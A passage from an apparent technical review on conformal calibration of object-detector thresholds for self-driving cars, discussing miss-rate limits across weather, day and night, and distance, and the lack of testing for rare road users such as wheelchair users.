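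Engineers could instead group the calibration images by the weather estimator's output. The limit on each group's miss rate then holds however often the estimator is wrong, as long as the mix of images on the road matches the mix in calibration. But the group labeled dry may include a small share of rainy images with a much higher miss rate than the rest. If rain becomes more common, these images make up more of the group and can push its miss rate over the limit.

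A common threshold that passes in every condition avoids the problem. Patel and Jung tried one for near and far distance. Its miss rate never clearly exceeded the limit, but it kept fewer correct detections at near distance than a threshold chosen for near distance alone. With the cameras that Taylor and colleagues tested, a common threshold would require the car to use the most cautious night threshold all day. The number of false alarms at night suggests that this would be impractical with the same detector.

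### Rare classes remain untested

Both studies leave out rare, safety-critical classes. Patel and Jung counted only cars. For their trade-off setting, Taylor and colleagues grouped objects into vehicles, two-wheelers and people, so a wheelchair user detected as a "person" counts as found. Their detector couldn't have used a more specific label because COCO has no wheelchair class. A limit on the overall miss rate barely protects a class this rare, because missing every wheelchair in nuScenes would add only 0.04 percentage points to the miss rate per object.

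No published work seems to have tested a limit on the miss rate for one rare class of road user in more than one kind of weather or place. Some of the data for such a test exist. *PMMA* provides more than 28,000 annotated images covering nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids, along with results for standard detectors and trackers. Embacher and colleagues designed SearchAD to test how well a system can find images of rare classes in a large collection, which is a different task from detecting them on the road. Only one of the datasets they combined contains all 90 classes.

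The limited evidence suggests that wrong labels will be a large part of the problem. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) says that detectors that accept any class name as a text prompt often label wheelchairs as pedestrians or cyclists, but it gives only an example and no rate. Lowering the threshold for "wheelchair" may not help. If non-maximum suppression ignores class, as in the SeqCRC code, a higher-scoring "person" box can delete the overlapping "wheelchair" box before any threshold applies.

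Miss rates also vary within common classes. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors miss people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, more often than people seen from the front or back. Hiding any body joint, such as a knee or an ankle, also raised the miss rate, and a wheelchair may well hide several joints.

Separate thresholds for each class would address this in principle, but *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a paper on defects in factory products, notes that such thresholds become too cautious to be informative for rare classes. It instead limits the average error over groups of items and gives severe defects more weight. A limit on the average could still hide a high miss rate for wheelchair users, as pooling classes can.
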